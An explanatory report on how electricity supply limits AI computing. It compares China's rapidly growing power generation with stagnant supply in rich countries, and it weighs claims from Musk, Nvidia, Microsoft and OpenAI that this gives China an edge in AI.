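# Electricity supply and AI competition between China and other regions

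## How electricity becomes computing capacity for AI

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, buildings full of computer chips that need large amounts of electricity. The chips train a model by fitting it to vast quantities of data, then run the model for its users. The United States and China lead the field. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding to its supply far faster, while the United States and its partners have most of the advanced chips. Analysts disagree about which advantage matters more. The answer depends partly on how many chips a given supply of electricity can run and how much of the cost of AI is electricity.

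### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which a plant supplies electricity or a machine uses it. For large plants and data centres, the usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), which equals 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power added up over time, and countries measure it in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh, roughly as much as Seattle. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the city's consumption at about 9 TWh a year.

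A plant's capacity, or nameplate capacity, is the most power it can deliver. Its capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 1 GW nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% produces 7.9 TWh a year, while a 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 20% produces 1.75 TWh. Four and a half such solar farms would match the nuclear plant's annual output, but they would produce nothing at night, when data centres are still running.

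The same calculation works for a whole country. According to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), the United States had about 1,250 GW of capacity and generated 4,178 TWh in 2023. At full power all year, those plants would have produced 10,950 TWh, so the national capacity factor was about 38%. Data centres could not buy most of the difference, because some plants lack wind or sun, some are under repair, and some exist mainly for the few hours of highest demand.

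Data centres also draw less power than their grid connections allow. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, forecast in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They estimate that this requires 148 GW of grid connections, because data centres use only about half of the connection capacity they request. Operators request the extra capacity as a margin for breakdowns and maintenance. The researchers acknowledge that the 50% figure is poorly documented, but comparing a forecast of connection capacity with one of average draw can easily lead to an error of a factor of two.

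### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity leaves a large plant at high voltage, which reduces losses, and travels along transmission lines to a substation near the data centre, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the building, cables carry the power past backup equipment to racks, which are refrigerator-sized cabinets that hold the servers. The servers' power supplies then feed the chips. A shortage at any of these stages can stop the flow, so a region with idle power plants may still be unable to supply a new data centre. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that a new transmission line can take four to eight years in advanced economies and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

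Some developers therefore generate power on site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was originally planned to run on its own gas plant first and connect to the grid as it grew. On-site generation shortens the path from electricity to computing but requires more equipment. According to the IEA, a site that relies on its own gas plants must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand for a reliable supply. AI servers' power draw can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to absorb the swings.

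Much of the electricity that reaches the site never reaches an AI chip. Epoch AI calculated the split for a site at peak operation from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 servers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). For every watt the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and internal links. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs draw, so the GPUs account for about 40% of its power. In a 100 MW data centre, the GPUs would draw about 41 MW, the rest of the servers 22 MW, and other computing equipment 9 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses would take nearly all of the remaining 29 MW, roughly, with cooling a substantial part of it. A rack of 72 of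 these GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), ten times as much as a common rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so pipes bring liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips.

The last multiplier is power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total site power to computing power. It is 1.4 in Epoch AI's breakdown, but 1.145 for AI sites in 2024 according to Smith and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because the higher figure describes the site at maximum load, while the lower one describes a year's total energy. A developer has to size the grid connection for the peak but pays for energy according to the year's use.

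### Whichever runs out first

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of compute, the calculating capacity available for AI. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it by comparing a chip's theoretical rate of 8-bit calculations with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. A chip with twice that rate counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect how fast a real system runs.

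With that unit the basic rule takes one line:

*Usable compute = the smaller of (1) the compute of the installed chips and (2) the available power divided by the power needed per unit of compute.*

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its models Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s in a Memphis data centre with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. That is at most about 1.5 kW of site power per H100. At that ratio, a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need up to about 750 MW to run them all.

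| Power available | Site power per H100-equivalent | Compute the power could run | Compute the company can use | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 1.5 kW | 667,000 | 500,000 | Chips |
| 600 MW | 1.5 kW | 400,000 | 400,000 | Power |
| 600 MW | 1.0 kW | 600,000 | 500,000 | Chips |

With 1,000 MW, a new power plant would add no compute, because 250 MW already goes unused. With 600 MW, a fifth of the chips stand idle, and adding more of the same chips would only increase the number idle. In the last line, more efficient chips make the chip supply the limit again, with no extra power. Where power is the limit, a gain in chip efficiency therefore increases compute just as new power supply would. A country with less efficient chips also needs more electricity for the same amount of compute, which matters for China.

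The rule applies to each site separately. Spare power in one province cannot run idle chips in another unless a transmission line connects them or someone moves the chips, so national totals can hide power shortages at some sites and chip shortages at others.

Aggregate figures make it hard to tell whether chips or electricity limits AI computing. Litowitz and colleagues calculated that the electricity American AI used in 2024 could have produced about 44,500 tokens (fragments of words) per day for every person in the world, compared with an estimated actual output of 125. They took the gap as a sign that hardware, not energy, was the constraint, but this does not follow, because AI data centres had already consumed that electricity and so none of it was left unused for lack of chips. Training took some of it, and the rest of the gap more probably reflects a low count of tokens or a low estimate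 of the energy each one needs. Evidence about particular sites, where chips are idle for lack of power or power is unused for lack of chips, is a better guide.

### How much power AI uses

The AI chips that the major manufacturers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025 would need at most about 30 GW, if all of them ran at full power at once. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other equipment. Peak demand is around 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands.

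AI servers draw less power on average than their rating. Smith and colleagues estimate a server's average power by weighting its working power and idle power by its utilisation, or how hard it works over the year. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rating. If a busy one drew its full rating, a training server at 80% utilisation would average 84% of its rating. For servers that answer users' requests, Smith and colleagues assume only 20% utilisation in 2030, because operators install enough machines for the busiest hours. Such a server would average 36% of its rating. These utilisation rates come mostly from conversations with industry experts. Assuming somewhat higher utilisation and idle power for the servers that answer users raises the 2030 forecast from 649 to 782 TWh for the same equipment.

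The best-known estimate of data centres' electricity use worldwide comes from the IEA and covers all data centres, including those not used for AI. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Another estimate for all data centres in 2025 is 788 TWh, but Our World in Data points out that it includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes.

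The largest single sites have now passed 1 GW. In November 2026 the largest was the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, in Tennessee, followed with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is likely to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first in the world by compute, although New Carlisle has more power.

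Compute is growing faster than power. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power at the largest site therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, which implies that each watt delivers about 43% more compute every year. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware improves at a similar rate, about 40% a year. By OpenAI's own figures, its power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about fourfold each year.

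Efficiency gains have thus slowed the growth of electricity demand but have not come close to stopping it. The same is true of training a single model. EPRI found that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Hardware became more efficient and companies let runs last longer, which spreads the energy over more days, but the peak power of a run still grew 2.2-fold a year. In August 2025 the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW. EPRI projected that they would draw more than 4 GW by 2030, partly because runs already lasted over 100 days and competing developers are reluctant to make them much longer.

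### What electricity adds to the cost

Despite this demand, electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI modelled a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned by a large cloud company and powered entirely from the grid. To compare purchases with yearly bills, the model spreads the price over the life of the equipment and adds the cost of capital. On that basis, $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year, and $1 billion of buildings, which last longer, costs $130 million. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year.

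In the model, equipment rated at 1 GW runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and cooling and losses add 14%, so the site draws about 0.81 GW, or 7.1 TWh over a year. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill is about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total cost. Chips, networks and buildings make up most of the other $7.9 billion.

A competitor that pays half as much for electricity would save $0.3 billion a year, cutting its total cost by 3.5%. Free electricity would cut the total by only 7%. The lifespan of the computing equipment matters far more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment has to be replaced after three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

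If the tariff stays the same but the grid can deliver only half the power, the bill again falls by about $0.3 billion. Half the servers sit idle, however, and the company still has to pay for them. It spends $8.2 billion on half the compute, so each unit costs nearly twice as much. With no connection at all, the company would still pay most of the $7.9 billion and get no compute, which is why a delay costs so much more than a high tariff.

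Electricity's 7% share of total cost is for one stylised American site with expensive American-designed chips. Cheaper or less efficient chips would raise that share, and on-site generation would probably raise the cost of the facility. But doubling the price of electricity would raise this site's total cost by only 7%, and a company that has already bought its chips will usually pay that to switch them on sooner. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) makes this argument and points to xAI, which installed gas turbines and brought a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days.

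## Electricity supply by country, and why China is counted separately

Comparisons of electricity for AI often separate China from all other countries. Electricity use outside China grew by about 16% over the past decade, mostly in developing countries. Elon Musk understated this growth in February 2026, when he told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Elon Musk* that electrical output everywhere outside China was "more or less flat", with "maybe a slight increase". He asked how anyone outside China would find the power to turn on the fast-growing supply of chips. His description is much closer to the truth for the rich countries, which have most of the advanced chips.

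### National supplies in 2025

China generated 10,580 TWh of electricity in 2025, a third of the world's 31,747 TWh, according to Ember, a research group that compiles national power statistics. The United States generated 4,520 TWh and India 2,082 TWh. China now generates more than the United States, the European Union and India combined, as Evans and Nam (2026) note in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

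The table draws mostly on Ember's data and its yearly survey, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). The growth rates for Europe, the Middle East and Africa come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), as the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported them. China's new capacity total is an official figure from The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk* (2026).

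| | Generation, 2025 (TWh) | Growth, 2015–2025 | Per person (MWh a year) | Main sources | New capacity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,747 | 32% | 3.9 | Coal 33%, gas 22%, hydro 14% | Solar 647 GW, wind 167 GW |
| China | 10,580 | 82% | 7.5 | Coal 54%, hydro 13%, solar 11%, wind 11% | 543 GW of all kinds |
| United States | 4,520 | about 9% | 13.1 | Gas 40%, nuclear 17%, coal 16% | Solar under 38 GW, wind 5.6 GW |
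| European Union | about 2,800 | −1% (all Europe) | 6.2 | Nuclear 23%, wind 17%, gas 17% | Solar 65 GW, wind 15 GW |
| India | 2,082 | about 57% | 1.4 | Coal 71%, solar 9%, hydro 9% | Solar 38 GW, wind 6 GW, hydro 4 GW |
| Japan | 1,030 | 0% | 8.4 | Gas 33%, coal 32%, solar 10% | Wind 0.6 GW |
| Gulf states | about 870 | 41% (all Middle East) | about 14 | Gas 70%, oil 22%, nuclear 5% | Saudi Arabia secured finance for 15 GW of renewables |
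| Africa | about 1,000 | 25% | about 0.6 | Gas about 40%, coal 24%, hydro 19% | 19 GW of solar panels imported from China |

The Gulf states here are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain, and some of their figures are for 2024. In the last column, only China's figure covers every kind of power plant.

Per person, China still uses much less electricity than the United States. Its use per person was below the world average in 2008, but is now nearly twice that average and higher than the EU's. The Gulf states, with about 60 million people, use slightly more per person than the United States, and they get nearly all of it from gas and oil. Africa has about 1.5 billion people and generates about as much electricity as Japan.

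China's lead looks larger when measured by capacity than by energy. China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, more than two-fifths of the 1,250 GW that the entire American fleet had in 2023. But Chinese electricity demand rose by 503 TWh that year, only 11% of American generation. Many of the new plants ran for just part of the year, solar farms have low capacity factors, and China's coal plants ran less than the year before.

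Totals also differ between sources. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,200 TWh and China's at just over 9,500 TWh. These figures measure net consumption, which excludes grid losses and the electricity that power plants use themselves. Both sets of figures, however, show world growth of about 2.8% a year over the decade.

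### Is output outside China flat?

Subtracting China from the world total is a simple test of Musk's statement. Demand figures work as well as output figures because the world uses almost exactly as much electricity as it generates. According to Fulghum and colleagues, world demand rose by 32% between 2015 and 2025, to 31,779 TWh, while China's rose from 5,802 to 10,573 TWh.

| Demand (TWh) | 2015 | 2025 | Increase | Growth |
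|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 24,100 | 31,800 | 7,700 | 32% |
| China | 5,800 | 10,600 | 4,800 | 82% |
| World outside China | 18,300 | 21,200 | 2,900 | 16% |
| Advanced economies | about 10,600 | about 11,000 | about 400 | about 4% |
| Developing economies outside China | about 7,700 | about 10,200 | about 2,500 | about 33% |

Electricity demand outside China grew by about 1.5% a year, compared with 6.2% in China. Even at the slower rate, annual demand outside China rose over ten years by slightly more than the EU uses in a year.

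The last two lines are estimates based on national totals and the IEA's finding that emerging and developing economies, including China, accounted for about 95% of the growth in world demand over the decade. Advanced economies accounted for the other 5%, about 400 TWh, nearly all of it in the United States. US demand grew by about 9% over the ten years, while Japan's didn't change and Europe generated slightly less in 2025 than in 2015.

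So "more or less flat" is an accurate description of electricity demand in Europe and Japan, and nearly accurate for the United States over the decade as a whole. It is wrong for the developing world, where demand outside China grew by a third.

Musk's claim was also going out of date when he made it. Demand outside China rose by about 980 TWh over 2024 and 2025, a third of the increase for the whole decade, although heatwaves pushed up the 2024 figure. Demand in the advanced economies rose by 1.6% in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The IEA forecasts that the world will use 5,400 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025 and that China will account for about 2,600 TWh of the increase. Countries outside China would add the other 2,800 TWh in those five years, about as much as they added in the previous ten.

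### What the grouping reveals and what it hides

Treating China separately makes sense partly because of its size. China accounted for about 62% of the growth in world electricity demand over the decade, so any average that includes it mostly reflects China. Fulghum and colleagues separate it for the same reason when they study fossil fuels. Outside China, generation from fossil fuels was 0.6% lower in 2025 than in 2018, while China's had grown by 1,145 TWh, so a world total would have suggested a general rise.

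China is also counted separately for a political reason. American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services abroad, restrict China's access to the best AI chips. Most data centres with those chips therefore have to get their electricity outside China. Someone in Musk's position, who buys American-designed chips by the hundred thousand, can't use China's new power plants to run them and depends on supply in the rest of the world.

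Countries outside China do not share a single electricity supply. India cannot send its electricity to Virginia, so growth in India's supply helps an American company only if the company builds its data centres in India. An average growth rate for these countries would describe few of them, because supply is growing fast in some and stagnant in others.

India is the largest country whose rapid growth the average hides. Its electricity demand grew by about 760 TWh over the decade, roughly a quarter of all growth outside China and about twice the American increase. Demand rose by more than 100 TWh in each of the four years before 2025, then by only 49 TWh, or 2.4%, in 2025, partly because unusually mild weather reduced the electricity needed for cooling by an estimated 32 TWh from 2024. The IEA expects Indian demand to grow by 6.4% a year to 2030, compared with 4.9% in China. A later IEA forecast,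 *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, puts growth in 2026 at 7% in India, 5.5% in China and close to 2% in America.

India's electricity system is still a fifth the size of China's, so the IEA forecasts a smaller increase over the five years to 2030, about 570 TWh compared with 2,600 TWh in China. The United States would add about 420 TWh and the EU about 300 TWh. Most of India's extra electricity will go to factories, homes, offices and air conditioners.

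Smaller systems are growing quickly too. In the Middle East, generation rose from 1,134 to 1,603 TWh over the decade as populations, industry, desalination and cooling expanded. Southeast Asian demand grew by 8.6% in 2024 and by about 3% in 2025, and the IEA forecasts growth of 5.3% a year to 2030. These regions matter to AI companies looking for sites abroad, but a comparison between China and everyone else doesn't show them separately.

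### What drove China's growth

According to the IEA, industry accounted for half of the growth in Chinese electricity demand over the past five years, even though weak domestic demand and trade restrictions held industry back in 2025. Population growth did not contribute to the recent rise, since China's population is now falling.

A comparison with India shows that China's electricity use grew because its development was heavy in manufacturing, not simply because it became richer. Average income in India, adjusted for prices, passed $10,000 a year in 2025, a level that China reached in 2010. Fulghum and colleagues found that India uses less than half as much electricity per person as China did at the same income. As average income rose from $5,000 to $10,000, yearly electricity use per person grew by about 1.5 MWh in China but only 0.5 MWh in India, where services make up more of the economy.

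The second cause is electrification, the replacement of fuels with electricity in factories, buildings and vehicles. Electricity's share of the energy that Chinese consumers and businesses use has doubled since 2005 and passed 27% in 2025, according to the IEA. In the United States and the EU it has stayed just above 20%. Evans and Nam put China's share at 30% and report an official target of 35% by 2030. Cars are a growing part of this shift, and 60% of the electric vehicles sold worldwide in 2025 were sold in China, according to the Energy Institute.

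Supply kept up with demand partly because state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid and own much of its generating capacity. They build to meet targets in national and provincial five-year plans, often before there are customers for the power, and can borrow cheaply from state banks. An American utility usually has to persuade a regulator that its customers need a new plant before it can recover the cost through their bills.

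Coal is an example of China building capacity ahead of demand. China continued to add coal plants in 2025, although its coal-fired generation fell by 71 TWh. One reason is that coal plants are increasingly used to back up wind and solar power. By mid-2024 China had refitted 360 GW of coal capacity to vary its output more easily, and it planned to refit the rest by 2027. A coal plant that runs mainly when wind and sunshine are scarce generates less electricity in a year, but the grid still needs its capacity.

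It is hard to say how much planning contributed to the growth. Building early was fairly safe because demand nearly always caught up. In 2015, during an economic downturn, Chinese demand grew by only 0.3%. Several years like that would have left the state companies with many unneeded plants. An American utility that had built at the Chinese pace after 2005 would have had that problem.

### Why American demand stood still

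American electricity demand was roughly flat for about two decades, until the early 2020s, while the population and the economy grew. The IEA attributes the stagnation across advanced economies mainly to more efficient equipment and changes in industry. Newer lights, refrigerators and motors did the same work with less electricity, and some factories that used a lot of power closed or moved abroad. Most cars still ran on petrol and many homes used gas heating, so electrification added little demand.

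The United States kept building power plants while demand was flat. Its coal generation has fallen by 1,279 TWh since its peak in 2007, while Fulghum and colleagues calculate that wind and solar generation has risen by 818 TWh. Gas plants made up much of the rest. The country rebuilt a large part of its electricity supply, but most of the new output replaced old output instead of adding to the total. China replaced old output and added to its total at the same time, on a larger scale, so its lead in growth is wider than its lead in construction.

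The long pause gave utilities little reason to plan for fast growth, and makers of turbines and transformers little reason to build factories for it. Both now have to expand. Musk told Patel that utilities were very slow because their past had been very slow. He was complaining as a customer, but his explanation fits an industry whose market grew by an average of only 0.6% a year between 2015 and 2024.

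American demand is growing again. It rose by 132 TWh in 2024 and 131 TWh in 2025, about 3% a year, and those two years account for roughly two-thirds of the decade's increase. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in 2025, according to the IEA's figures in Energy Connects, and a cold winter also added to demand. The EU, by contrast, used 2,774 TWh in 2025, about 100 TWh less than in 2019, because high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led heavy industry to cut production. The IEA doesn't expect EU demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

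### Three figures for China's new capacity

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, and two figures for its future expansion seem to conflict. A five-year plan calls for 1,500 GW more, an average of 300 GW a year, which would be almost half less than in 2025. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, projects that China will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, or about 680 GW a year, which would be a quarter more than in 2025.

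The first figure is what China built in one unusual year. Developers hurried to finish wind and solar farms before June 2025 because new rules were about to expose them to market prices. Some of those projects would otherwise have been finished later. But the pace of construction held up better than expected in the second half of the year, so the rush explains only part of the total.

The second figure is a plan, and China has tended to build at least as much renewable capacity as planned. The government aimed to have 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that level in 2024. A plan for 300 GW a year is therefore weak evidence that construction will slow to that rate.

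BloombergNEF's 3,400 GW is a model projection from the company's base case, the Economic Transition Scenario, and is almost six times its projection for the United States, according to The Business Times. The definition of solar capacity can also widen the gap between such figures. Solar panels produce direct current, which equipment at the site converts to alternating current for the grid, and developers often install more panels than the equipment can handle at full output. Ember's figure of 378 GW for Chinese solar additions in 2025 counts the capacity of the panels. The official Chinese figure for that year is lower, so subtracting 378 GW from the official total of 543 GW would understate the non-solar capacity that China added.

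Most new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, so a capacity factor of 15% to 20% is a reasonable assumption for the mix. At that rate, the plan's 1,500 GW would produce about 2,000 to 2,600 TWh a year, close to the 2,600 TWh by which the IEA expects Chinese demand to grow by 2030. The 3,400 GW in BloombergNEF's projection would produce about 4,500 to 6,000 TWh a year, far more than the expected growth. The excess would have to replace electricity from existing plants, mostly coal, or go to waste.

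The plan is therefore roughly what China needs to meet new demand, and the larger figure would also require a rapid move away from coal. Past experience suggests that construction will exceed the plan. But even if BloombergNEF is right, China's usable electricity will not grow in proportion to its capacity, and the 3,400 GW figure is a poor guide to how much power would be available for AI.

### Data centres' share of the growth

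AI makes up a much smaller part of electricity growth in China than in the United States. BloombergNEF projects that data centres will account for 38% of the growth in electricity demand in the United States between 2024 and 2030, but only 6% in China. By 2030 they would use almost 7% of all electricity in the United States and 2% in China. In China, industry and electric vehicles will each add more to demand than data centres.

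The contrast comes almost entirely from demand growth in the rest of the economy. Applying BloombergNEF's shares to the IEA's forecasts of total growth from 2025 to 2030 suggests that data centres will add about 160 TWh of demand in each country, although this estimate is rough because the two forecasts cover slightly different periods and use different methods. This demand is a small addition to an expansion that China would be undertaking anyway, but it is one of the main reasons for expansion in the United States.

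Forecasts for American data centres vary widely, and many are higher than BloombergNEF's. The IEA expects data centres to account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. Smith and colleagues forecast that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, which would be about 13% of American electricity use and nearly twice BloombergNEF's share. An error of that size would change the outlook for the whole American power system. In China, data centres would account for only about 11% of the growth in demand even if they added twice as much as in this rough calculation.

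## The case that electricity favours China

Several prominent people in the AI industry think China's lead in electricity could become a lead in AI. Elon Musk goes furthest. The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft support parts of the argument, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has taken a version of it to the White House. Put together from their statements, it runs as follows:

1. Chip output is growing exponentially. Musk told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that production of AI chips was rising by 40% to 50% a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Of 15GW AI Power Shortage In 2027*.
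2. Electricity outside China is not keeping up. Musk put the growth of available power there at 10% to 20% a year.
3. Chips without power are useless. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has spoken of chips in inventory "that I can't plug in".
4. China can overcome its shortage of advanced chips faster than other countries can build power plants and grids. Musk told Patel that China would be making "pretty compelling chips in three or four years".
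5. The advantage in AI computing therefore passes to China.

### How the premises fit together

Musk has improved the second premise. In February 2026 he called output outside China nearly flat, which was true only of rich countries. The 10% to 20% growth he gave in September can only describe power available to data centres, since total electricity use outside China grew by about 1.5% a year over the past decade. The change doesn't weaken the argument, which depends only on a difference between two growth rates.

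Musk also said that analysts expected AI chips to be short of at least 15 GW of power in 2027. His growth rates roughly reproduce that figure. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold since 2022 need 30 GW. If the power supply exactly matched that at the end of 2025, and chips then grew by 40% a year and power by 20%, the gap at the end of 2027 would be 16 GW. With growth rates of 50% and 10%, it would be 31 GW. Spare power at the start or more energy-efficient chips would delay the shortage. The predicted date has already moved a little since January, when Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that chip production might outrun power "maybe even later this year".

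If the first three premises are right, computing outside China will grow only as fast as the power supply there, and some American chips will sit idle. These premises do not show that China would gain, since export controls stop the owners from sending the idle chips to Chinese data centres. China will overtake only if it gets enough chips of its own while the power shortage elsewhere lasts, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise.

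Musk argues that China lacks only the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and Chinese factories cannot buy them. Musk told Patel that China would otherwise be producing "vast numbers of chips". In July 2026 he said, without offering technical evidence, that China was closer to solving the problem than most people realise, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

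He told Patel that power is slow to build because American utilities take a year just to study a large new connection, and gas turbines are sold out through 2030 for companies that want to build their own plants instead. Only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes inside these turbines.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes AI as a five-layer cake with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and applications. At a Washington event in December 2025, he said that China had twice as much energy as the United States, The Business Times reported. On this view, a country that leads in chips and models still depends on energy. But the analogy doesn't show how much extra electricity would make up for a given shortage of chips.

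Nadella's remark is the most concrete evidence, and also the narrowest. In a late 2025 podcast interview, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, he said that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and water already in place, rather than the supply of chips. That supports the third premise for at least one large buyer. However, a lack of warm shells can result from construction delays as well as from a lack of power plants, and Nadella was talking about Microsoft's sites, not about China.

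OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, used the phrase "electron gap" for China's lead over the United States in adding power capacity. The company's chief global affairs officer used it again the next month in a letter to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025). He wrote that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, about an eighth as much. He concluded that America could not keep its advantage in AI if the gap persisted and regulation continued to hold back new plants.

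The gap again looks wider in capacity than in usable energy, though China leads on both. Lehane's capacity figures for 2024 differ by a factor of more than eight, while Chinese electricity demand grew slightly less than four times as much as American demand in 2025. Musk also exaggerated the gap when he told Patel that China would pass three times American output in 2026. The IEA's growth forecasts imply a ratio of about 2.4.

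### A "solved problem"

The other half of the case is that Chinese AI companies do not have to worry about power. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), she said that she was not an energy expert and was passing on what she had heard in meetings.

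David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity at a Shanghai consultancy, told Roytburg that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80% to 100%, while American regional grids typically run with 15%. The reserve margin is the capacity beyond expected peak demand. Much of China's capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available at the peak. Fishman said Chinese planners welcome data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply", and that the country could run its idle coal plants more if AI grew faster than renewables.

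Fishman attributes the difference to financing and planning. Most American investors want a return within three to five years, but a power project may take ten years to build and pay off. The Chinese state pays for capacity ahead of demand and accepts that some projects will fail. He expects the gap to widen unless the United States drastically changes how it builds and pays for energy infrastructure.

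Ma has since qualified her claim, writing in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* that China had solved the problem "at least for the near term". Its difficulty now, she wrote, was turning power into computing, because its own chips use more electricity for the same work. She also cited an estimate from the bank Macquarie that through 2030 China's AI sector would need power equal to only 1% to 5% of what the country had added in the previous five years, compared with 50% to 70% for the United States.

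That estimate may be too optimistic. Global Times, a state newspaper, reports official projections that China's computing centres will use about 800 TWh in 2030, up from 170 TWh in 2025. The increase of 630 TWh would be about a quarter of the growth that the IEA expects in China's total electricity demand, several times the share that BloombergNEF projects. China would still find it easier than the United States to meet demand from data centres, but they would use a good deal of its new supply.

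### The modest version

The modest form of the argument is that China has an advantage in cost and speed. Huang, Ma and Fishman claim little more than this. Global Times similarly argues that a power shortage limits how far the United States can use its better chips and models, while China benefits from cheaper power and faster construction.

Cost is the weaker part of the case. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on price, which will depend on the output and cost of electricity. Industry insiders told Global Times that electricity often makes up more than 60% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the chips and the building. When these are included, electricity is only 7% of the total cost in Epoch AI's model of an American site.

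A new project in Zhongwei, in north-west China, sells data centres wind and solar power for 0.36 yuan (about 5.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.34 cents at Epoch AI's American site. The Zhongwei price would cut the American site's total cost by about 2.5%, which is too little to decide the competition between companies whose chips and models differ by much more.

Connection speed matters more, because a company waiting for power still has to pay for its chips. Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centres. But a fast connection helps only a company that has chips, and a Chinese developer without them is in no better position than Nadella, who has chips he cannot power.

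Evidence for the modest version should therefore appear by about 2027, if Musk is right about the date of the shortage. To support it, Chinese companies would have to bring similar amounts of computing into service sooner than American ones, or sell AI more cheaply because of their electricity. Low Chinese prices alone would not be enough, since they could also come from smaller models or thinner profit margins.

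### The strong version

Musk has gone much further, saying in a January 2026 podcast that, on current trends, China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", according to People's Daily Online's *China will ‘far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute’*. A month later he told Patel that China would "utterly dominate" without breakthrough innovations in the United States. By July he was more cautious, saying that Chinese companies were doing well with relatively little compute, so with a lot of it there was "a good chance that they would be the leaders", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can China Overtake US In AI?*.

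A shortage of power outside China would not be enough for China to draw level in compute. If power for AI outside China grows by 15% a year and hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, compute there could still grow by up to 60% a year. If China started with a tenth as much compute as the rest of the world, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have to multiply its compute by about two and a half every year to draw level in five years. China might have enough electricity for that, but it would also need a vast supply of chips.

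People's Daily Online cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips would rise from 34% in 2024 to about 82% by 2027. Self-sufficiency is the share of a country's chips that it makes itself. The forecast is weaker support than it appears, because this share also rises when imports fall and can be high even if the country has very few chips.

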